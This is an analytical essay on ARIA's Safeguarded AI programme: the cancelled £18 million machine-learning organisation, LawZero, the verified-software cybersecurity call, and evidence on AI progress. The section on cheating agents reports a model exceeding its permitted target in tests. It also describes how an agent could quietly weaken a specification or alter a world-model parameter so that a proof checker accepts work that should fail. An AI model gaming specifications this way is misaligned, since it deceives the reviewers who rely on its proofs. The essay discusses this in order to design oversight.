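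Pay would have made the most difference to how far the budget went. Employing 25 people at an average of £200,000 a year each, including overheads, would cost £10 million over two years and leave £11.6 million for computing, security and everything else. At £450,000 each, they would cost £22.5 million, more than the whole budget. ARIA wanted world-class machine-learning researchers, whom the AI companies also wanted to hire.

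The new organisation would also have had only its first five months to hire researchers, set up a secure site and approve the requirements for the tooling teams' software.

ARIA described the £18 million as money to "kickstart" the work, and it looks adequate for that. A small team could have found out which methods were promising and perhaps trained a certified controller for a modest system. But the money was probably too little to also meet all the other requirements. An organisation with 20 researchers has to spend more than a tenth of what one with 200 spends on a secure building, legal advice and a chief executive. If ARIA meant "world-class" security to include resistance to a determined state, the security alone could have left too little money for much of the research.

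### LawZero's route

LawZero's technical aims overlap with ARIA's. LawZero's "Scientist AI" is supposed to understand the world and answer questions truthfully, without acting in it. One planned use is to estimate the probability that another AI system's action would be harmful, and to block the action if it is too high. ARIA wanted its safety verifier to do much the same.

In its launch statement, LawZero (2025) said it had chosen to be a non-profit to insulate itself from market and government pressures. Its first money came from private donors, including the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Mila, a Quebec research institute that Bengio had founded, incubated the project and then became its operating partner. A team inside an established institute can start research before it has built its own organisation. ARIA's rule against direct hosting by universities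 would have made a similar start harder in Britain, though partnering with a university was still possible.

Larger sums followed. A Gates Foundation grant helped bring the total above US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. In February 2026, Canada's AI minister said that LawZero was raising money to expand to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). That September, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million (roughly £160 million) from Canada and Germany, about nine times ARIA's planned award. The money will pay for an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada (Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*).

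A commitment on this scale makes it harder to stay insulated from governments. LawZero may be freer with two government funders than ARIA's organisation would have been with one agency supplying most of its budget. But LawZero has asked its board and advisory council, whose members include the former Swedish prime minister Stefan Löfven, both to safeguard its mission and to guide its fundraising. These duties could conflict if a major funder wanted something contrary to that mission. ARIA's question about money and governance concerned this kind of conflict.

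LawZero has published at least some of its theory, including a July 2026 paper with a new mathematical framework. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the framework as a formal safety case for its approach. ARIA published theory too, but through the tooling area. Its machine-learning organisation would have treated concrete algorithmic ideas as secret by default, so a similar paper might have needed the board's approval. Keeping such a paper secret would have prevented outside experts from finding errors in its safety argument.

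The biggest difference was the order of events. LawZero announced the first members of its board and advisory council about seven months after its launch, when research was already under way. ARIA wanted applicants to settle almost everything before it paid for any research. ARIA's order is better for the legal form and the ownership of inventions, which are difficult to change once there are investors and valuable technology to fight over. It is less clearly right for security, which could have been tightened as the research became more valuable. A smaller first award, with the legal protections in place from the start, would have shown sooner whether the research was worth protecting. LawZero's route would have been hard to copy, though, because it depended heavily on Bengio's reputation, and few other founders could have raised $30 million before they had results.

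## How the selection was stopped and where the £18 million went

ARIA meant to choose the machine-learning organisation in two rounds. In the first, ARIA (2025) offered planning grants to up to five teams. Each team would have the equivalent of one or two full-time staff and three and a half months to write a full proposal. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* put the budget for this round at £1 million, enough for £200,000 each, and invited late applications. The second round, the competition for the £18 million, was open to everyone, including teams without a planning grant. By the time it opened, ARIA had funded what it called "a handful of teams".

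| Date | What ARIA did or planned |
|---|---|
| 2 April 2025 | Opened Phase 1, the planning grants |
| 25 June 2025 | Opened Phase 2, the single £18 million award |
| 1 October 2025 | Deadline for Phase 2 proposals |
| 17 November 2025 | Planned date for telling applicants the result |
| 28 November 2025 | Published an interview explaining the cancellation |
| Beginning of 2026 | Planned start of the winning team's work |
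| May 2026 | Published a new programme thesis and a cybersecurity call |

Dalrymple gave no date for the decision in the November interview with ARIA. He said it had not occurred to him that they could abandon the selection "so close to applications closing", which suggests they decided in the last days or weeks before 1 October.

### The decision

Dalrymple mentioned to Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that they would more likely than not end up funding nobody. The technology officer asked why they didn't just stop the selection. Dalrymple quickly agreed, and ARIA's chief executive approved the idea on a call.

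Dalrymple was pessimistic mainly because he thought a dedicated team was worth much less than when the programme began. The quality of the applicants had little to do with it. He now expected many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop to "come online soon by default". Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had also exceeded expectations. He stressed that he was responding to four or five models in a row rather than to one surprise.

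The timing was hard on the applicants, who had probably done most of the work on proposals of up to 50 pages and had asked donors to promise millions of pounds. It was also odd, because the proposals would have contained evidence about the forecast. ARIA had asked every applicant to predict how much its work would add to general progress, and planned to finish reviewing the answers by mid-November.

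Applicants had a motive to exaggerate, so their predictions might not have changed Dalrymple's mind. Stopping early also spared them from competing for an award that ARIA did not expect to make, and gave ARIA a little more time to redirect the money, with just over two years of the programme left. But it meant that ARIA cancelled the area without looking at the best available arguments for keeping it.

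### How long a dedicated team would have stayed ahead

Dalrymple's argument depends on timing as much as on ability. A specialised team is useful for as long as it can do something that general-purpose models can't:

lead = date when general-purpose models gain an ability − date when the team has it working.

Suppose the team starts in January 2026 and takes 18 months to build a good assistant for writing grid models. If general-purpose models would take 42 months from the same date to become equally good, the team has a lead of 24 months. If those models improve twice as fast, they catch up after 21 months, and the lead shrinks by seven-eighths, to 3 months.

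These figures are invented, but they show how a moderate surprise about AI progress could justify a drastic change of plan. A new organisation was especially vulnerable to such a surprise because it would have spent some of its 18 months hiring researchers and setting up a secure site, and better AI does little to speed up either task.

The argument is weaker if the team could have used the better models in its own research, as ARIA had asked applicants to plan for. If that cut the work from 18 months to 12, the lead would be 9 months instead of 3. The argument is also weaker for abilities that AI companies had little reason to develop. They were already training models to write code and prove theorems, but it is less clear why they would try to make a grid controller small enough to verify. Dalrymple expected "many" of the abilities to arrive by default, but did not go through the four objectives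 in the interview to say which.

### Why tools looked like a better use of the money

General progress would make the team less valuable but could make the tools more valuable. Suppose an engineer can audit 5 AI-written changes to a grid model in a day, and a better interface would raise that to 10. The interface adds nothing if the AI assistants produce only 4 changes a day, but it doubles the number the engineer can check if they produce 40.

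This argument could also count against funding the toolkit, because tools are software and the METR data that Dalrymple cited measure how well AI does software work. If models were about to acquire the abilities of a specialist machine-learning team, they might soon be able to write the toolkit too. Dalrymple partly allowed for this by wanting a toolkit that AI systems could extend themselves, but ARIA may still have paid people to write software that AI could have written cheaply a year later.

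The case for investing early is stronger for the modelling language and the methods of human review. A shared language is useful only once many groups have adopted it, and auditors need time to learn which review methods they can rely on. Better models don't automatically produce that adoption or experience.

### Lower hopes of an international agreement

In ARIA's thesis of May 2026, Ammann added that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely, but she did not discuss the evidence for this judgement. It was a considerable change from August 2024, when ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) expanded on ideas for international cooperation, including joint working groups, shared funding and information exchange.

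Ammann attributed the reallocation of the £18 million to the pace of AI progress. She gave the programme a new goal, making society more resilient, because the prospects of agreement between companies and states had worsened. Those poorer prospects also removed part of the original reason for the machine-learning area, since showing that safe systems can compete achieves less if companies and states will not agree in time.

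Resilience does not depend on an agreement between countries, because a country that installs better-protected software in its power stations is safer whether or not its rivals do the same. But it could fall behind if it confined its most capable AI to a gatekeeper workflow and its rivals did not.

ARIA gave a related reason for redirecting the applications area in 2026. That area was meant to demonstrate a safer way of supplying AI, in which customers receive a verified product for a particular job instead of access to a general-purpose chatbot. According to ARIA, the speed of AI progress had disproved "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". People can use dual-use AI for both good and harm. Supplying verified products is less valuable to the public if people can also get the dangerous abilities from general-purpose chatbots, though a grid operator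 would still have reason to prefer a verified product.

### The handover from Dalrymple to Ammann

Ammann was Programme Director by the time the new thesis appeared, and ARIA presented the change as an ordinary handover. As ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains, directors usually serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, and Dalrymple had served almost three. ARIA wants fixed terms to push directors to drop projects that aren't working, which fits the speed of the decision in 2025.

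The new director was unlikely to reverse that decision because she had taken part in the conversation that led to it. ARIA still listed her on a web page as Programme Director in mid-October 2026. In late November her profile was missing from that page without explanation, which may only reflect an edit to the page.

### What the £18 million was added to

The transfer more than doubled the money for building the toolkit. In early 2025 ARIA had offered £14.2 million for the toolkit's software and interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Ammann wrote that the extra money would make the tooling more ambitious and get it built sooner. By May 2026 ARIA had allocated all of the area's funds.

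It is hard to trace the money further. The £18 million, the £14.2 million and the £22 million that ARIA later committed to cybersecurity add up to £54.2 million. That would leave less than £5 million of the programme's £59 million for everything else, including the theorists, the social scientists and the first round of applications projects. Some of these sums probably overlap, or ARIA may not have spent all the money it offered.

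Dalrymple had originally aimed the toolkit at controllers for physical systems such as grids. In November 2025 he wanted to extend it to software, computer hardware, systems of several AI agents, and knowledge that is harder to formalise. The intended users were now large numbers of AI agents working in parallel, each on its own copy of a model, with software to merge their changes. The database would store an agent's theorem only if the agent supplied a proof that passed the checker.

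The cancellation also left the tooling teams without the organisation that was to approve their requirements and later maintain their code. Ammann listed maintenance of the open-source toolkit among the questions the programme still had to answer.

### What became of the four objectives

| Objective | Where it survives in the 2026 thesis | What ARIA dropped |
|---|---|---|
| World-modelling | Interfaces with which people and AI write, question and audit models together | AI assistants fine-tuned for the job |
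| Coherent reasoning | A language for expressing both probabilities and ranges, and ways to query models efficiently | Research on training networks to answer probability questions |
| Safety verification | Theory of certificates, and a database that keeps certificates and counterexamples for AI agents to use | A dedicated team training AI to search for certificates |
| Policy training | A main controller, monitor and backup, as one possible application | Research on training controllers that can pass verification |

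Safety verification lost the least from the cancellation. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active projects led by Alessandro Abate, on certifying AI agents, and Mirco Giacobbe, on supermartingale certificates. Both had worked on the learned certificates for circuits and control systems that made the objective plausible.

Coherent reasoning lost the most, because it was largely about training neural networks. Its disappearance may also have raised the standard of proof. In August 2024 ARIA had accepted estimates that become correct only with unlimited computation, but the certificates Ammann listed in 2026 can all establish a definite result. This may be because proofs are more feasible for the software ARIA now wanted to verify, rather than because anyone at ARIA had decided that estimates were a mistake.

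The toolkit can still be used for world-modelling and policy training, but both now rely on models that other organisations have trained. These are a reasonable substitute for world-modelling, since a general-purpose model can already read papers and write code. They leave a larger gap in policy training, because someone still has to produce a controller that performs well and is simple enough to certify, and a better interface won't do that.

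ARIA also cancelled the next call for applications to physical systems, which further set back the plan to compare certified controllers with uncertified ones. Existing projects could finish, and a few might get extensions. One, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. Teams like this were supposed to supply the benchmarks for the machine-learning organisation's controllers. Without that organisation or a new round of applications, no one is clearly responsible for the experiment that would have tested Dalrymple's claim about competitiveness. Ammann's thesis postpones work on controllers for energy and transport until the tools have matured, and she had not decided whether to open another applications call in 2027.

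### The cybersecurity call

Dalrymple already had a different demonstration in mind in November 2025. His leading idea was a formally verified firewall to protect the open-internet connections that water systems, power grids and air traffic control now use instead of dedicated wires. He wanted results soon because AI was making sophisticated attacks possible for more people. Software gives researchers feedback much faster than physical infrastructure does.

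On 20 May 2026, ARIA opened a £20 million call for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The US defence research agency DARPA had already produced such software through HACMS, a programme it ran from 2012 to 2017 under Kathleen Fisher, who later became ARIA's chief executive. This included flight-control software, some of it for a manned helicopter, that expert attackers could not break. The main obstacle was the labour required. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. ARIA hoped that AI would now do most of the search for proofs.

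Software is much easier to model than a grid. An attacker on a network can only send bits to a program, and engineers can in principle describe everything the program might do in response. In practice they also need an accurate description of the processor, which often exists only as hundreds of pages of prose. A compiler can also introduce a flaw while translating a correct program. ARIA therefore wanted proofs to cover the source code, the compiled program and eventually the chip.

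It left out attacks that trick staff, exploit careless configuration or tamper with suppliers. By the estimates ARIA used, the attacks it included cause 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave most of that cost for other defences to prevent.

One of ARIA's example targets is the software that controls which devices can connect to each other on a private network using WireGuard, a system for encrypted connections. The specification is roughly that only authorised devices can find and connect to each other, and that this stays true whenever an administrator adds a device, changes its keys or withdraws its access. For example, an attacker with a stolen laptop could not keep using its permissions after an administrator withdrew them. The proof would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that the system for verifying people's identities is reliable.

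The funded teams work in eight-week sprints. They build and verify a component for six weeks, and then a central red team spends a week trying to break it. In the final week, the funded teams study the red team's report and choose their next target, which ARIA has to approve. The red team can watch the work throughout but must come from a different organisation. ARIA chose short cycles because it could not predict how quickly AI would improve and wanted to set harder targets as AI improved.

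ARIA expected each building team to have two to four people and a budget of £2.5–3.5 million, including an average of up to £200,000 per sprint for computing. Over seven sprints, computing could take up to £1.4 million, nearly half of a typical budget. Much of the money once meant for training specialised AI has therefore gone to tools for AI agents, while the applications teams spend heavily on running models that other people trained.

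The red team is there because a proof covers only the attacks that the specification excludes. Ammann made the same point in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, her appeal for applicants in SoTA Letters, writing that getting the specification and its assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". A week of unsuccessful attacks is weak evidence that the specification and assumptions are right, as Dalrymple had argued about red-teaming in general. But here red-teaming supplements a proof, so the attackers can concentrate on the assumptions behind it.

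By late November 2026, ARIA had committed £22 million to eight projects, somewhat more than it had planned. Their targets range from software for containing AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices. In early December ARIA was still accepting proposals from building teams but had not set a date for the next round of reviews. A team that started on 1 September would by then have completed one sprint and most of a second, so it is too early to judge whether AI has made this kind of verification practical.

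### From secret methods to open tools

ARIA had always planned to make the tools open and keep only the machine-learning methods secret. Moving the money from machine learning to the tools therefore made the programme much more open, without ARIA having to publish anything it had planned to hide.

ARIA also gave up the plan to keep a powerful model in a secure box. In her appeal, Ammann invited teams to "take whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on". The checker still protects them from false proofs, but people and AI now write the specifications together, without the old plan's explicit limit on the assistants' abilities. A capable and deceptive assistant could do more damage in the specifications. Ammann acknowledged part of this problem in the thesis by leaving open whether frontier models would remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

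Dalrymple hoped AI companies would also train their next models on the toolkit, beyond just using it, because it would supply difficult tasks with reliable feedback. A model rewarded for passing tests can write code that works only in the tested cases. Requiring a proof prevents this, because a proof has to cover every case. But a model could still exploit a weak specification. With the one in Lahiri's example of two lists, it could earn full reward for a program that always returns an empty list, and the checker would be right to accept the proof.

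This plan is in tension with ARIA's original fear of misuse. ARIA had wanted to keep methods for making AI meet arbitrary specifications secret, but it now hoped to help the leading companies teach their models much of that skill. Dalrymple did not discuss this conflict in the November interview. His forecast had already weakened the case for secrecy, but good training material could still help models gain the skill sooner, and would spread it to everyone who uses those models.

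Starting with cybersecurity probably reduces the danger. A defender has to rule out every attack, which is what a proof does, whereas an attacker needs only one that works. Attackers could still benefit, because a failed attempt to prove a program secure may produce a counterexample, which could show them a way into widely used software. ARIA requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs, so they will have to fix such flaws before publishing.

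The 2026 thesis treats misuse mostly as a subject for social scientists. Ammann wanted research on how the people affected by a specification can help write it, and on how institutions can remain accountable as AI does more of their work. Applications teams may also keep sensitive components private. But under the thesis nobody has the power to refuse to release a tool, which ARIA had intended to give the machine-learning organisation's board. ARIA can reject a team's next target, but it cannot choose who uses the toolkit or what they specify once the toolkit is public.

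## Whether general-purpose models supplied the missing abilities

Dalrymple forecast that general-purpose models would soon gain "by default" many of the abilities the machine-learning team was meant to develop. The forecast is hard to test because he gave no date and did not list the abilities, though the four objectives are the obvious candidates. "By default" presumably meant that AI companies would develop the abilities for their own reasons, without money from ARIA.

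The team would have worked from January 2026 to the end of 2027, which suggests the latter date as a deadline for the forecast. As of December 2026, that is about a year away.

### Time horizons

ARIA illustrated Dalrymple's interview with a chart of METR's time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and times them. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified notation the curve is

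P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the human time, h is the horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. With h at four hours and k at 1, the model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the figures for several models using a larger set of tasks. The new estimates were lower for old models and higher for recent ones.

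| Stage of the programme | Model | Horizon on the original tasks | Horizon on later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First thesis, February 2024 | GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Selection stopped, about September 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Interview, November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | – |
| End of 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |
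| Latest reading, November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | About a working week, on a newer set again |

On the original tasks, the horizon grew 16-fold in the 21 months between the releases of these versions of GPT-4 and GPT-5. METR's long-run trend, a doubling every seven months, would have produced an eightfold rise, so Dalrymple had good reason to think that progress had sped up. But when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in the month of the interview, it called the result an on-trend improvement. A comparison of two models is also noisier than a trend across many models.

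All these figures are rough. METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 75 to 350 minutes. The January task set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. By May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR then added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results that November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

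Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI, so a tenfold rise in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes the early part of the rise since GPT-4 less impressive. It only slightly weakens the evidence that changed Dalrymple's mind, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached about an hour in early 2025, and GPT-5 reached three and a half hours that summer.

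The larger problem is that METR's older tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. The people METR times are also new to the task, unlike an engineer who has run the same substation for 20 years. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at nine other benchmarks and found domains where AI could replace only seconds or minutes of human work. AI agents also did substantially worse when METR scored their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

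A 50% success rate is more useful for some of ARIA's objectives than for others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps with the mixed group if there is a way to recognise a success, such as a proof checker. If each attempt at a certificate has a 50% chance of working, five independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one valid certificate, and the checker rejects the failures. Repeated attempts at a grid model are less useful because engineers have to audit each draft.

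### The Epoch Capabilities Index and MirrorCode

In the 2026 thesis, Ammann also cited the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. Because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, Epoch AI can work out how hard each benchmark is and place all the models on one scale, even after the older benchmarks have become too easy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

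Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would have risen from GPT-5's 150 to about 168 by November 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, so general progress shows little sign of having slowed since the cancellation.

A higher score does not show that a model has become better at modelling a grid. Abilities improve at different rates even in two subjects that AI companies care a lot about. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

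Ammann's most concrete example came from MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test of long programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, and ARIA quoted an estimate that a human engineer would have needed 2 to 17 weeks. Ammann used this to support the claim that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. The claim goes well beyond the example, but the result is still impressive, and it came only about five months after the interview.

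Writing a world model resembles this task, because both produce a program that has to behave like something that already exists. But a world model is harder to test. An engineer can run the old program on any input and compare its output with the new program's, but can't switch off three power stations to check a grid model's predictions.

### Machine-checked mathematics

The best evidence for Dalrymple's forecast comes from formal proof, which was central to the safety-verification objective. On 4 September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had started a multi-year project in 2024 to write a proof of the theorem in Lean, a programming language in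 which a computer checks every step.

Anthropic's agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), they wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Dozens of agents worked in parallel, all running an internal model about as capable as Claude Fable 5.1, with some direction from one researcher. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, explains that they did not have to discover the argument because they followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's proof rather than the more modern route Buzzard had chosen.

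The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. The solution was Prove2Me, a platform designed by the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng and collaborators at Columbia University. It keeps a shared graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so an agent can see which statements are ready to work on.

Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a repeat of the experiment without Prove2Me or a researcher steering the work. The team consisted of 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, with a command line, a file editor, ordinary version control and a standard database. One agent led the team and assigned work to the other 999. They finished in 28.7 hours, generated a third as much text as the first team, and wrote a proof one-seventh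 as long. But they started with a one-sentence sketch of the route, 59 intermediate milestones, and 47 lemmas that the first team had proved.

In September, the model succeeded only with specialised software, but by November a better model succeeded with general tools. If ARIA had kept its plan for a dedicated machine-learning team, that team would probably have spent much of its time on improvements like Prove2Me, and general models could have overtaken them just as quickly.

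The same worry applies to the toolkit that received the £18 million, since it includes a database for many agents to work on proofs together. However, both of Anthropic's teams did depend on Lean and its library of existing mathematics. ARIA's modelling language is meant to do a similar job for systems that involve both physics and chance, so it seems a safer investment than software for coordinating agents.

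A certificate for a controller could be far shorter than either of Anthropic's proofs, but nobody has yet written out the argument for it. That matters less now that AI can also find new arguments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. However, a suitable proof may not exist, or may be far too large to find. ARIA conceded in 2026 that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable", and hoped that learned certificates would do better.

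These results show that general-purpose models can carry out enormous proofs once somebody has stated the problem precisely, though none of them involves a controller for a physical system. ARIA's cybersecurity teams are now relying on that ability for software, where problems are easier to state precisely than they are for a grid.

### Research and judgement

Coherent reasoning and policy training needed new ways to train neural networks, so it matters how well AI can do real research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work to criticise forecasts based on METR's chart. At 80% reliability, the time horizons that Naam extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would exaggerate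 the gap, though Naam tries to answer this objection. But gathering facts about a grid from old drawings and busy engineers is much more like the companies' everyday work than like a benchmark.

METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, got a similar result when testing six models on Epoch AI's own office work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

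Designing an evaluation is much like writing a safety specification, because in both the author has to anticipate how a system could satisfy the wording and still behave badly. The weak results here are a reason to doubt that general-purpose models can yet be trusted with specifications, even if they are good at proofs.

So far, Dalrymple looks right about proof search, and probably right about much of the work of drafting world models, since AI now writes large programs well. AI is further behind on the judgement that those models require. There is much less evidence on coherent reasoning and policy training, which needed new research as well as good engineering.

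### Cheating agents and the checker

Greater ability doesn't make a model trustworthy. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never did, but one test is weak evidence of how it would behave in other situations.

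Even a low rate of cheating would be a problem for a large project. An agent with a 1% chance of cheating on each task has a 63% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. In a team of 1,000 such agents, about ten would cheat on any given task, and engineers would have no easy way to identify them.

A proof checker makes much of this cheating harmless, because it rejects a false proof however persuasively an agent argues for it. Anthropic's 1,000-agent experiment was set up much like ARIA's original plan. The agents worked in sealed environments without internet access, a classifier examined every command and file edit before it ran, and Lean checked the proofs.

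The checker cannot tell whether an agent has proved the right theorem, but this was simple to check in the Fermat project. *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), reports that Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the agents' theorem was identical to the one in Lean's mathematical library. The proof also relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Without these checks, an agent could have proved an easier theorem under the same name, or assumed most of what it was supposed to prove.

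No library contains the correct specification of a safe power grid. Suppose an agent cannot prove that the toy grid's frequency stays within its limit at every step up to the tenth. It could rewrite the specification to cover only the tenth step, and the checker would accept the new proof. It could also change the variance in the world model from 0.04 to 0.01, which would turn a failing bound of 5.8% into a passing one of 0.36%. A reviewer could easily miss that one changed digit among thousands of legitimate edits.

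Engineers can prevent the crudest version of this by not letting the agents that search for proofs edit the specification or the world model, but they still have to trust or audit whoever writes those documents. In its 2026 thesis, ARIA expects trust to concentrate "into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as proof search grows. Progress since 2025 has made proofs much easier to produce, so a larger share of the remaining risk now comes from the parts that only people can check.

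### The case for cancelling

Dalrymple's main argument, that general progress would overtake a small specialised team, looks stronger now than when he made it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the pace of research at one leading company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

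If this is right, progress began to speed up around the time ARIA stopped the selection. In the earlier example, which used invented figures, a doubling in the speed of general progress cut the team's lead from 24 months to 3. METR's estimate suggests that such a doubling was realistic.

Better models would have helped the team too. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours of active work as those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This pilot tested only one task, which suits AI well because success can be measured by timing the script. Recruiting staff or interviewing grid engineers would probably speed up much less.

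The team would also have had to pay for this help. If 25 researchers each used $2,000 of AI a day for 230 days a year, the bill over two years would be $23 million, most of the organisation's minimum budget of about $29 million. An AI company can run its own models for less than it charges customers. A small non-profit might therefore have had to use much less AI than its competitors, or employ far fewer people.

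ARIA's schedule made matters worse, because the full description of the modelling language was not due until September 2026. Any model the team fine-tuned before then would have learned only an unfinished version of the language, so most of the useful fine-tuning would have had to fit into the last 15 months.

### The case for keeping the team

The best argument for the team is that AI companies had much less reason to work on uncertain physical systems than on mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in those two subjects because software can check the answers automatically. It is harder to use for a grid model, where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

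Dalrymple hoped that companies would train their AI models on the open toolkit, which would partly address this. It could work well for certificates, because a checker could score a proof about a grid as easily as a proof about numbers. Such training would not provide the same feedback on whether the model of the grid was accurate, and it would not necessarily lead anyone to develop small, efficient controllers.

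Prove2Me also shows how much specialists can add to an existing model. General tools replaced it within about two months, but companies compete fiercely in mathematics. A similar advance in grid modelling might have stayed useful for years because fewer people were trying to improve on it. The team's lead in each ability depended on how much attention that ability was getting elsewhere, and Dalrymple's evidence was mostly about software.

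An independent team working in the public interest could have been valuable even if it did not stay ahead. When METR studied Anthropic, the company had the right to remove confidential information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A public-interest organisation with its own researchers would have learned first-hand what models could do, and could have advised ARIA without an AI company's permission. Its independence would have been limited, since it needed a frontier model from elsewhere and planned to keep many of its own methods secret.

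The team would also have tested Dalrymple's forecast by comparing its own progress with that of off-the-shelf tools. ARIA could have kept this work without creating an £18 million organisation. A few researchers could have written a set of tasks for each objective and tried every new general-purpose model on them. They could then have concentrated on the abilities that were not improving, probably starting with controllers small enough to verify.
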